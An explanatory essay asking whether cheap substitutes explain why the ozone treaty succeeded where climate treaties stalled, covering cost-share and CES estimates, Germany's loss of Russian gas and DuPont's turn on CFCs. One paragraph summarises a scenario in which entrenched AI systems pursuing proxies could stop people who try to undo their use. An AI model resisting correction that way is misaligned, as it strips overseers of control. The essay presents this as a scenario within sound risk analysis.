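# Substitutes, economic entrenchment and the cost of correcting diffuse harms

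## The argument that harms are corrected when substitutes exist

A diffuse harm is damage spread across many people or over a long time, so that no single victim has much reason to fight it. A thinner ozone layer, for example, slightly raises almost everybody's chance of skin cancer, but nobody who falls ill can trace the tumour to a particular spray can. Societies have corrected some diffuse harms within a couple of decades of discovering them and have let others grow for much longer. A common explanation is that the harms corrected quickly came from products with available substitutes. A substitute is anything that does the same job as the harmful product, whatever its price or quality, such as a roll-on deodorant in place of an aerosol.

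Writers usually make this argument by comparing two treaties, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein did at length in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Manufacturers put synthetic gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve CFCs by 1998, and in 1990 they agreed to end several of them altogether. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent.

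Efforts to limit greenhouse gases were less successful. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a target for rich countries to bring their emissions about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012 and put no limits on developing countries. The United States refused to ratify it, and American emissions rose by 15.8 per cent between 1990 and 2004. In its simplest form, the argument is that countries gave up CFCs because they could afford the replacements, but have not given up fossil fuels because their economies depend on them.

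### Who makes the argument

The New York Times editorial *The World Solved the Ozone Problem. It Can Solve Climate Change* (2019) argued that carbon emissions had no "relatively expeditious technological fixes" of the kind that existed for CFCs. It cited similar fixes for other pollutants, such as scrubbers for power stations and catalytic converters for cars. Global warming, by contrast, needs carbon-free electricity, electric vehicles, an end to deforestation, different farming and different diets, all at once. Parker and Young, in *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*, likewise count "available and affordable" substitutes among the causes of the treaty's success, and warn that this advantage is hard to duplicate. The Los Angeles Times' *The healing of the ozone layer gives hope* adds that fossil fuels are central to the global economy.

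None of these writers treats substitutes as the only cause. The New York Times lists them as one of three reasons. Sunstein argues that they matter because they lowered the costs in American officials' calculations, whether formal or rough, of what each treaty would do for the United States. His figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency for Montreal and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

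| Expected effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |

Substitutes directly affect the cost row, but swapping the two treaties' costs would not change either verdict. Montreal would still have repaid the United States about eleven times over at a cost of $325 billion, and Kyoto would still have lost money at $21 billion. On these numbers, the verdicts differ mostly because the benefits do. The Environmental Protection Agency expected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls on CFCs, whereas Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100.

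That does not refute the argument, because a treaty's benefit depends partly on how much its members will pay. Kyoto's expected benefit was small because its cuts were shallow and China and India had no targets, and Sunstein thinks it plausible that the two countries refused targets because of the expense. Cheap replacements for coal and oil might have produced a deeper treaty with more members and a larger estimated benefit. He also holds that Montreal's low expected cost "dampened both public and private resistance", a political claim that could be true even where the benefits would have justified a higher cost. He claims only that the figures are close to what the people in charge believed, not that they are accurate.

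### Premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following to be true:

- Affordable substitutes for CFCs existed, or the industry could see them coming, when governments decided to act.
- Those substitutes weakened the resistance of producers and users, and the treaty would have failed, or come much later, had the resistance stayed strong.
- Fossil fuels had no comparable substitute during the years when climate agreements stalled.
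- No other difference between the two problems explains the two outcomes as well.

Proponents of the argument are vague about whether substitutes come before or after rules. According to *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a reply to the editorial from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, CFC producers had substitutes that were available or "in the pipeline". Sunstein writes that substitutes arrived faster and more cheaply than anyone expected, and that earlier American restrictions on CFCs gave American companies a strong reason to look for them. But if a rule led to the substitute, the substitute cannot also have made that rule possible. The argument could still hold if the prospect of a replacement was enough, but the practical advice would change. A government that thinks substitutes must come before rules will wait and fund research, while one that thinks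 rules bring about substitutes will legislate first.

Legal Planet is more specific than the editorial about how substitutes weakened resistance. The handful of companies that made CFCs also sold plenty of other chemicals and stood to sell the replacements, so they could lose a product line without losing the business. Many fossil fuel companies have almost no other revenue, and their customers include nearly everyone who generates power, drives, farms, heats a building or runs a factory. Parker and Young add that fewer companies means fewer parties able to block a deal. These are good reasons to expect an easier fight over CFCs, but only some of them are about substitutes. Whether an industry is small or diversified is a separate question from whether its product has a good replacement.

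The premise that fossil fuels lack good substitutes is easier to defend for 1997 than for any recent year. In 2019 Legal Planet said that nothing matched them for concentrated, portable energy, that wind and sunshine were intermittent and that the public disliked nuclear power. That same week, the New York Times pointed to a dramatic fall in the cost of wind and solar power.

Most of the disagreement is over rival explanations. One is that people could picture the damage from ozone loss. Bagenstose (2022), in *Humanity healed the ozone hole*, reports the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon's rule of thumb that people solve an environmental problem when they can perceive it, the stakes are personal and the solutions are practical. Substitutes are relevant only to the third condition. Sunstein also gives weight to the vividness of skin cancer and of a "hole" over Antarctica, and in 2007 he could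 find no equivalent event for the climate.

Another rival explanation, from the New York Times, blames much of the delay on the fossil fuel companies' campaign of denial. Legal Planet answers that the CFC industry fought less hard because it was small and had substitutes. If so, the denial campaign was a result of the lack of substitutes rather than a separate cause. The CFC industry's earlier conduct gives this some support. Producers ran a campaign in the 1970s, when they had fewer substitutes to sell, and a DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative".

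The explanation that Legal Planet itself prefers is harder to reconcile with the argument about substitutes. The countries that emitted most CFCs lay at high latitudes, near the growing ozone holes, and so expected to suffer most from them. With greenhouse gases, the heavy emitters and the likely victims are different countries. Sunstein cites estimates by Nordhaus and Boyer that 2.5 °C of warming would cost India 4.93 per cent of its national income and Africa 3.91 per cent, but the United States only 0.45 per cent and China 0.22 per cent. In 2000 the United States and China together produced about 35 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. The estimates are old and Sunstein himself calls them speculative, but they show why a government could have rejected a climate treaty even if fairly cheap substitutes were available. Comparing the two treaties cannot settle how much weight each explanation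 deserves, because they differ in too many ways and, as Sunstein acknowledges, there are "only two data points".

### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

A good substitute is not enough to get a diffuse harm corrected, because the people who would pay for the correction are better placed to lobby than the people who would gain from it. Suppose that a product does £10 of damage a year to each of 50 million people, and that replacing it would cost five manufacturers £50 million a year each. Society would be £250 million a year better off with the substitute. Yet hardly anyone will give up a morning to write to a politician over £10, and each victim can hope that somebody else will write. Each manufacturer could sensibly spend millions on lobbyists, lawyers and research of its own. The manufacturers may well prevent the change, even though the substitute is worth buying.

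The manufacturers here are incumbents. An incumbent is a company, workforce or region that earns its income from the existing technology. One example in Britain was Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers.

Something close to the example happened in Europe. After the warnings of 1974, American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half, and in 1978 the federal government banned CFC propellants for nonessential uses. Sunstein stresses how little people had to give up, since spray cans are not central to daily life. Solomon makes the same point about the switch to roll-on deodorant, asking, "What could be easier than that?" European shoppers could presumably have bought roll-ons too, but the public took little interest, producers warned of heavy expense and the loss of tens of thousands of jobs, and most governments settled for voluntary codes.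 Britain, for which CFC exports were an important source of foreign exchange, led the opposition to binding rules. Europe then overtook the United States as the largest source of CFC emissions. The two had much the same substitute available, but they differed in whether the public was concerned and how much the incumbents stood to lose.

Sunstein also describes a case that counts against the argument. In 2006 California passed a law to return its greenhouse gas emissions to the 1990 level by 2020, a cut of about 25 per cent against the expected trend. There was no cheap replacement for fossil fuels, and the state acting alone could not have measurably changed the climate. But voters cared, and a governor facing re-election had reason to please them. Sunstein concedes that this challenges his account, but notes that lawmakers may have hoped the rule would speed the arrival of cheap technology,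 and that they could relax it if none came. Even so, public pressure can evidently get a costly rule enacted, if not necessarily carried out, without a substitute.

Countries face a similar problem, since each would like the others to pay for cuts that benefit all of them. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had no incentive to wait for others. Developing countries did not see the same advantage, so richer countries set up a fund, initially of $400 million, to help bring them into the agreement.

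### Collingridge's dilemma

The products discussed so far were already in wide use by the time anyone objected to them. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is usually the case, because avoiding a technology's bad effects requires both knowing what they are and being able to change the technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change because few machines, jobs or habits depend on it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the obstacle at this later stage as "constituencies that have accreted around the technology". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review Collingridge's work in light of current worries about responsibility and accountability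 in innovation.

Entrenchment is the equipment, skills, jobs and political interests that build up around a technology between its early and late stages and raise the cost of abandoning it. A suburb laid out for cars is entrenched because its residents, garages and shopping centres would all lose something if driving became impossible. Many writers call this "lock-in".

By Collingridge's reasoning, CFCs should have been hard to control. They had been in use for decades and brought in billions of dollars by the time Rowland and Molina published, yet governments controlled them anyway. The argument from substitutes could reconcile this with Collingridge's dilemma, because a service often becomes more entrenched than the particular product that provides it. People relied on refrigeration and air conditioning, but few cared which gas the equipment used. Where a replacement lets users keep the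 service and most of their equipment, and lets producers keep their customers, correcting a harm late need not cost much more than correcting it early.

Carbon dioxide fits the dilemma much better. According to the New York Times, President Johnson asked Congress to curb carbon dioxide emissions in 1965, nine years before the first warning about CFCs, and in 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then an aide to President Nixon, raised the possibility of having to "stop burning fossil fuels". Officials had at least an early warning of the harm, but power stations, cars and farms that depended on fossil fuels had been accumulating for generations, and officials had no other way to run them.

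Artificial intelligence raises the question again because some researchers expect it to become entrenched before societies understand its faults. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world that hands more and more decisions to systems trained to pursue measurable proxies for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes in place of less crime. People correct the proxies until the job becomes too complicated for them. There may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Reducing the dependence "might itself be very expensive". Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that a society that had delegated this much would eventually be unable to undo it, both because "you don't have any other options" and because the systems could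 stop anyone who tried. This is a scenario, not a finding. The older cases can show what happens when a society lacks other options, but the resistance to giving up CFCs came from the companies that sold them, so that case can't show what happens when the technology itself can resist.

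## How to estimate the cost of giving up an input

Whether a substitute is affordable depends on its supply as well as its price. If users can buy as much as they need, the extra cost is the added cost per unit of input replaced, multiplied by the number of units. If part of the supply disappears and nothing replaces it, the cost is harder to calculate and can be much higher.

### Paying more for a replacement

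Let s be an input's cost share, meaning the part of a product's total cost that is spent on that input. Let p be the substitute's price divided by the old input's price. If manufacturers keep using the same quantities of everything, the cost of the product rises by

s(p − 1)

because the input used to take up s of the total and now takes up sp. Suppose that refrigerant makes up 1 per cent of the cost of a refrigerator (an illustrative figure). A replacement at five times the price makes the refrigerator 4 per cent dearer to produce, and one at ten times the price makes it 9 per cent dearer. A bus company that spends half its budget on fuel is in a very different position, since a fuel only 20 per cent dearer would raise its costs by 10 per cent.

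The formula gives an upper bound when users can economise. They can always buy the old quantities and pay s(p − 1) extra, so they will do something else only if it costs them less. If refrigerant becomes five times as expensive, a refrigerator maker might seal the pipes better and fill each machine with half as much. If the better seals cost nothing, the cost increase falls from 4 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

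This bound assumes a drop-in substitute, one that works in existing equipment. If the new refrigerant needs a different compressor, designing and fitting it is an additional cost. The bound must also use the price sellers would charge once everybody wanted the substitute. That price may be higher than today's if few factories make the substitute, or lower if production gets cheaper with scale.

### Doing without

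When an input is cut and nobody can sell a replacement, users have to stretch what is left by adding labour, insulation or better machines, or by making something else. Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = [aE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, E is the quantity of the threatened input, say energy, and X is the quantity of everything else that goes into production. All three are multiples of their starting levels, so each begins at 1. The number a is E's cost share at the start. The last symbol, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily users can replace one input with others. If E becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to X, users reduce the ratio of E to X by about σ per cent. At σ = 0 they cannot change the recipe at all, and output falls in step with E. At σ = 1 they adjust so readily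 that E's share of spending never changes. (At exactly 0 and 1 the formula breaks down and economists use its limiting forms.)

Nine economists used this function in March 2022 to think about Germany losing its Russian energy. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, set a at 0.04, roughly the share of gas, oil and coal in German national spending, and treated 0.04 as the lowest elasticity worth considering. With X held constant, the function gives these losses of output:

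| Elasticity (σ) | Energy cut by 10% | Energy cut by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.04 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Bachmann and colleagues discuss only the 10 per cent cut at this cost share; the last column applies the same formula to a 30 per cent cut. At an elasticity of 0.04, tripling the cut multiplies the loss by almost thirteen, because the function limits how much energy users can save. With these numbers, they can reduce the energy in each unit of output by at most an eighth, however much labour and machinery they add. A 10 per cent cut stays within that limit, but a 30 per cent cut goes far beyond it, and past the limit output falls nearly one for one with energy.

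How much a company spends on an input, whether gas or an AI system, is therefore a poor guide to how much it would lose without it. Energy is 4 per cent of costs in every row of the table, yet losing 30 per cent of it reduces output by anywhere from 1.4 to 30 per cent.

The 20 per cent figure illustrates this and is not a forecast. Bachmann and colleagues judge an elasticity by what it implies for prices. At an elasticity of 0.04, a 10 per cent cut makes energy almost ten times as expensive, which they call "borderline reasonable". With a 30 per cent cut, energy would take up more than 99 per cent of all spending, and no real economy would keep producing the same things in the same way at such prices.

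The table also shows how much even an expensive substitute is worth. If the economy could buy the missing 30 per cent of its energy elsewhere at three times the price, replacing it would add 2.4 per cent (0.3 × 0.04 × 2) to the economy's costs by the cost-share formula. Going without it would reduce output by a fifth at an elasticity of 0.04.

### Time and equipment already paid for

Users can replace more of an input when they have longer to do it, a tendency economists call the Le Chatelier principle. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) give the example of a glass furnace. Switching one from gas to fuel oil overnight is probably impossible, but a German firm did it given enough time.

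Energy demand responds much more to price over longer periods than within a year. Bachmann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nearly 2,000 estimates of this response, which equals σ in the CES function if the quantity and price of other inputs stay fixed. The average elasticity for natural gas is 0.18 within a year and 0.68 over longer periods. For heating oil, it is 0.02 within a year and 0.19 later. If gas is 1 per cent of costs, a 30 per cent cut in gas reduces output in the function by about 0.9 per cent with the short-run elasticity and 0.4 per cent with the long-run one.

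Much of the delay comes from equipment. Suppose a factory has a coal boiler. A new coal boiler would cost £40,000 a year, with the purchase price spread over its life, plus £60,000 a year to run. An electric boiler would cost £50,000 a year to buy and £45,000 a year to run. If the factory goes electric when the old boiler wears out, it saves £5,000 a year. But if the coal boiler has ten years left and no resale value, its purchase price is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot recover. Scrapping it now saves only the £60,000 annual running cost and adds £95,000 a year for the electric boiler, so the factory is £35,000 a year worse off for ten years, or £350,000 in total. The cost of switching therefore depends on how much life the old boiler has left.

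A rule that bans new coal boilers and lets the old ones wear out avoids most of that sacrifice, but the harm lasts longer. An early announcement also helps, because owners can stop buying equipment that they would later have to scrap. Bachmann and colleagues wanted the German government to commit to high fossil fuel prices for several years, even if Russian gas kept flowing, so that households and companies would start adapting before they had to. They worried that people would wait if they expected bailouts and emergency rationing.

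### The forecasts for Germany

Germany got about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Oil and coal could come by ship from elsewhere, but gas came mostly through pipelines and Germany had no terminal for importing it in liquefied form. Bachmann and colleagues assumed that other suppliers could replace only 5 of the missing 55 percentage points. Power stations could save another 20 by burning coal instead. Households, industry and services would then have to get by with 30 per cent less gas.

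They estimated the damage in more than one way. A detailed model of trade between 30 industries in 40 countries put it at 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of GDP. The CES function, with an elasticity of 0.1 to reflect how hard gas is to replace, gave 2.2 per cent. The paper's headline range was 0.5 to 3 per cent, with the upper end set higher to allow for effects that the models left out. They assumed that the government and the central bank would prevent a slump in consumer spending from adding to the damage.

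German industry expected something far worse. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" The fear was that a gas shortage would stop glass production, the lack of glass would stop the bottling of medicines, and so on down the supply chain. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models. A study funded by a business association predicted a loss of 12.7 per cent of GDP, and one funded by the trade union federation predicted 8 or 12 per cent, depending on the scenario. Germany's central bank, which was not an interested party, also produced a high estimate, of 5.1 per cent.

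A small change in the elasticity of substitution can produce the gap between 2 and 12 per cent. If gas makes up 1 per cent of costs and its supply falls by 30 per cent, the CES function gives a loss of 2.3 per cent at an elasticity of 0.1 and about 11 per cent at 0.05. Nobody can measure an elasticity that precisely for a shock with so few precedents, as Bachmann and colleagues acknowledged. They favoured the lower figure because nearly all published estimates of the elasticity were above 0.1 and because the higher losses implied absurdly high gas prices.

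Governments also had reason to discount what engineers and executives said about their own plants. A single furnace may have no alternative to gas while the economy as a whole has several, because customers can buy the product from a different plant or another country, or switch to something else. Moll and colleagues call reasoning from the furnace to the economy a "micro-to-macro fallacy". They add that companies which had bet on Russian gas gained by exaggerating their dependence on it. BASF warned that its huge Ludwigshafen site might have to shut, but later said the site could run on half its usual gas. Like the CFC producers who warned of lost jobs, these companies were incumbents, and governments turned to them for advice because they knew the technology best.

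### What happened when the gas stopped

The German government kept buying Russian gas, but Russia cut deliveries through the main pipeline from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Moll and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original forecast, reviewed the results the following year. German GDP grew by almost 2 per cent in 2022 as a whole, but it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used 20 per cent less gas than its average for the same months of 2019–2021. Industry used 26 per cent less and households 17 per cent less.

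Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by nearly 20 per cent, but the feared cascade did not happen, and the rest of industry declined only slightly. This was partly because of trade. BASF, for example, cut its German production of ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas to make, and imported ammonia from its plants abroad. The rise in gas prices also stayed within the range that forecasters had thought plausible. Gas rose from about 1 per cent of national spending to about 4 per cent at its peak, and Moll and colleagues' rule of thumb associates a rise of that size with a loss of roughly 1 per cent.

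Tarek Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the predictions had proved correct, and said the cut-off was possibly a major shock for BASF but not for the economy as a whole. He added that the predictions assume that prices still reward people for using less, and that governments often get this wrong. Germany mostly got it right. Moll and colleagues describe a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year and saw the price rise from 5 to 25 cents, which raised its bill from €500 to €2,500. A price cap of 12 cents would have lowered the bill to €1,200, but the household would then have saved only 12 cents, rather than 25, for each kilowatt-hour it cut. The government instead credited households with a fixed sum based on their past use, €1,040 in this example, so the household still saved the full 25 cents.

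### Objections to the review

Moll and colleagues find that mild temperatures explain less than 13 per cent of the gas saved in 2022. Bad luck in electricity kept gas use up, because faults at French nuclear reactors and a drought that hit hydroelectric dams forced Europe's power stations to keep burning gas. On the same consumption, Germany could also have got through the winter if Russian gas had stopped in April rather than August. It imported about 100 terawatt-hours from Russia between those months and ended the winter with 160 in storage, so it would still have had about 60 left. Moll and colleagues concede that an earlier stop would probably have pushed prices up sooner or further.

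GDP is a doubtful measure of the damage. The forecast loss was relative to what Germany would have produced had it kept its gas, which nobody can observe. James Hamilton (2023), in *Discussion of "The Power of Substitution"*, pointed to the weakness of the German economy, although its troubles had begun before the invasion and he accepted that the forecast was largely correct. GDP also measures what a country produces, not what its people can afford. When imported gas becomes more expensive, Germans get poorer even if their factories make as much as before. Moll and colleagues know this, and defend the original forecast for having also estimated the fall in national spending, but they report the outcome mostly in terms of GDP and industrial production. In 2022 German real wages fell by more than in any year since at least 1950. The cut-off did not cause all of that fall, because gas prices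 had been rising since 2021, but it makes the damage harder to call "manageable".

The paper acknowledges that its model left out the spiral in which high energy bills reduce spending in shops, shops lay off staff and spending falls again. In later models that included it, the worst case was between just under 3 and 3.4 per cent of GDP, so the omission does not support the estimates of 12 per cent.

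Whether the result applies to another case also depends on people's motives. In the comment published with Moll and colleagues' paper, Hamilton suspects that many Germans saved gas out of civic duty during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An elasticity that partly reflects wartime solidarity may be too high for a country trying to give up something its people like.

The main limitation is that Germany never faced the shortage in the forecast. Extra gas from Norway, the United States and other countries equalled about 33 per cent of previous consumption, whereas Bachmann and colleagues had allowed for 5 per cent. They had also expected power stations to save a great deal of gas, but the stations saved almost none. Industry and households together used about 22 per cent less gas, compared with the 30 per cent cut assumed in the harshest scenario. If the elasticity is very low, losses in the CES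 function rise steeply between a 22 per cent cut and a 30 per cent cut, so the mild outcome in the winter of 2022–2023 is limited evidence about the effects of a deeper cut.

Most of what replaced Russian gas was gas from elsewhere, which was expensive but a perfect substitute, since it worked in the same boilers and furnaces. Moll and colleagues make the related point that climate policy reduces the supply of emission permits for everyone, whereas the cut-off removed a single seller. A country that wants to stop using a harmful product altogether cannot just switch suppliers and has to rely on whatever else can do the same job.

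## CFCs: how substitutes were developed and why producers changed sides

CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, which made them a great improvement on the toxic or flammable gases in early refrigerators. Manufacturers first sold them as refrigerants in 1928 and later used them to propel aerosols, blow bubbles into insulating foam and clean circuit boards. Almost nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they can drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock calculated that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997).

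The loose chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), then loses it again when it meets a single oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

A good substitute would therefore behave like a CFC but contain less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. All HCFCs still contain some chlorine, while HFCs contain none. As the economist Eugenie Dugoua points out in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), chemists had known of such molecules for decades. Companies already made HCFC-22 in bulk. For most of the others, nobody yet knew how to produce them cheaply, whether they were safe to breathe or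 how well they would work in existing equipment.

### Substitutes that nobody would buy

DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, owned more than half of American production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they posed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

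By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had found several possible replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and the company then stopped funding the work. Dugoua, drawing on Edward Parson's history of the ozone negotiations, dates the end of the industry's research to about 1981 and says manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". A refrigerator maker had no reason to pay more for a gas that cooled no better, particularly when its competitors could keep buying CFCs.

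The industry also did not expect governments to force a switch to substitutes. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences put ozone depletion at 2 to 4 per cent, well below scientists' earlier estimates of 10 to 15 per cent. People who disagree about whether substitutes were "available" before the Montreal Protocol are therefore partly describing the same facts. Laboratories had promising molecules, but customers could not order most of them.

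The American aerosol ban of 1978 did little to encourage the development of substitutes. Pump sprays and roll-ons were so easy to adopt that nobody needed to invent anything, and Dugoua finds no sign that the ban encouraged research on replacements for other uses. But the ban did damage the CFC business. American producers had too many factories and could not raise their prices, which stayed flat for more than a decade after adjusting for inflation. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the global market because the United States acted alone.

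### Why DuPont backed a limit

In June 1986 two scientists in DuPont's Freon division, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to reassess the threat to ozone using up-to-date production figures. By then, sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. Steed and McFarland found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried, and DuPont concluded internally that production should not rise further. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont waited for a trade association of CFC producers and users to publicly support an international limit, then did so itself that September.

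Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also expected to make money from the substitutes. CFCs had become a commodity that it sold to large customers at heavy discounts. The substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times as much, and each would need difficult chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. Few companies could manage that, so those that did would face less competition and could earn better margins. DuPont expected to sell less, because some users would recycle or switch to other products, but the higher price could more than compensate. It later planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of CFC demand with HCFCs. At five times the price, 40 per cent of the volume would bring in twice the revenue, though HCFCs would also cost more to make.

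The high price of substitutes, which had ended the research around 1981, was thus part of their attraction by 1986. If anything, the expected price had risen, although the two estimates come from different accounts and may not be comparable. DuPont changed sides because it had come to expect rules that would take the cheaper CFCs off the market, not because substitutes had become cheap. Without such rules, it could not have sold the substitutes.

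A worldwide limit suited the largest producers best. They had the laboratories and capital to make the new chemicals, whereas small producers, especially in developing countries, would lose their CFC sales and have little to replace them with. DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to another American law, which might again have left European companies free to sell CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe use the phrase "the green and the greedy" to describe the resulting alliance between environmentalists and companies that stood to gain from regulation.

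Buyers could bear the higher price of the substitutes because refrigerant was such a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator or air conditioner. Maxwell and Briscoe found that the price ultimately caused few problems. Buyers worried more about the equipment they already owned, billions of dollars' worth of which needed CFCs for servicing. A gradual phase-out would let much of it wear out before supplies ran down. Some of the new chemicals, HFC-134a, HCFC-123 and HCFC-141b, were also close to drop-in substitutes. Their vapour pressures were similar to those of the main CFCs, so users could adopt them with little change to their machines.

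DuPont gave a different account of its motives. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its managers, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already settled its commercial direction in 1986. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the science was a pretext. Sunstein finds DuPont's reasons unclear and thinks public relations probably mattered too. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue in 1986, so it had a much larger business whose reputation it wanted to protect.

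DuPont's shift before 1988 was limited. The Environmental Protection Agency and environmental groups wanted to eliminate CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. It supported the Montreal Protocol partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law.

DuPont's plan only partly worked. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce. It also restricted HCFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute. HFC-134a contains no chlorine, but it also turned out to be a regulatory risk because it is a powerful greenhouse gas.

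### Testing whether the treaty led to the inventions

European producers suspected that DuPont supported a treaty because it had secretly made a breakthrough. Sunstein likewise attributes the American industry's change of position to "significant progress in producing safe substitutes". Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, instead believed that the treaty had pushed companies into work they had thought impossible two years earlier. This would be induced innovation, which is invention prompted by a rule or a price rise that makes the old way costly.

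Dugoua tested this by counting the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 potential CFC substitutes. Twelve of the substitutes came from a December 1988 industry study and two from histories of the period. She searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for every English name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Both counts were low and roughly flat until 1987, then rose steeply.

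That rise might have been part of a general boom in chemical research, so she needed a comparison. She started with a list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which also have many industrial uses but which the ozone treaty did not affect. From these she chose the 28 whose counts had moved most like those of the CFC substitutes before 1987. Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the substitutes. If patents per substitute rose from 5 to 28 a year while patents per comparison molecule rose from 5 to 7, the estimated effect would be 21 extra patents a year per substitute.

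Each substitute gained an estimated 21 or so extra patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Articles rose by about 13 a year per substitute up to 1995, or 576 per cent, which the paper's introduction rounds to 500 per cent. These estimates adjust for the documents' subjects, measured with software that sorts texts by their vocabulary.

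For each molecule, the adjustment drops any year in which no document mentioned it, because the software has no text to classify. Dugoua also reports unadjusted estimates that keep those years, and they are lower. When she leaves those years out of the unadjusted calculation, the result is almost the same as the adjusted one, so dropping them accounts for nearly all of the difference.

The main method also counts some patents several times, because almost 40 per cent mention more than one substitute. She therefore made a separate estimate that treats all 14 substitutes as a single molecule and counts each patent once. It compares the substitutes with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985.

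| Method | Extra patents a year | Increase | Extra articles a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for subject (per molecule) | 21 | almost 400% | 13 | 576% |
| Difference-in-differences, all years kept (per molecule) | 16.5 | about 300% | 7.6 | about 350% |
| Synthetic control (all 14 together) | 84 | 135% | 49 | 177% |

The percentages in the middle row compare her coefficients with the same pre-treaty averages. The synthetic control is a better measure of how much additional inventing took place, since a patent that names five molecules is still one patent. Even by that measure, patenting more than doubled.

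Dugoua found no sign in monthly patent data that companies had been hiding a finished technology before the treaty. A company with one would have needed to patent it quickly once the treaty was signed, before a competitor did, which should have produced a burst of applications in late 1987 and early 1988. Applications rose gradually instead, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Secrecy would also have been difficult because producers had to test the chemicals with their customers. Of the 566 companies that filed patents related to the substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, although the other 13 per cent filed 57 per cent of the patents.

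This makes it unlikely that any company had secretly finished a substitute, but the largest ones did have a head start. In the weeks after the treaty, DuPont and another American producer, Allied, applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. The two companies had presumably done some of the work before the treaty.

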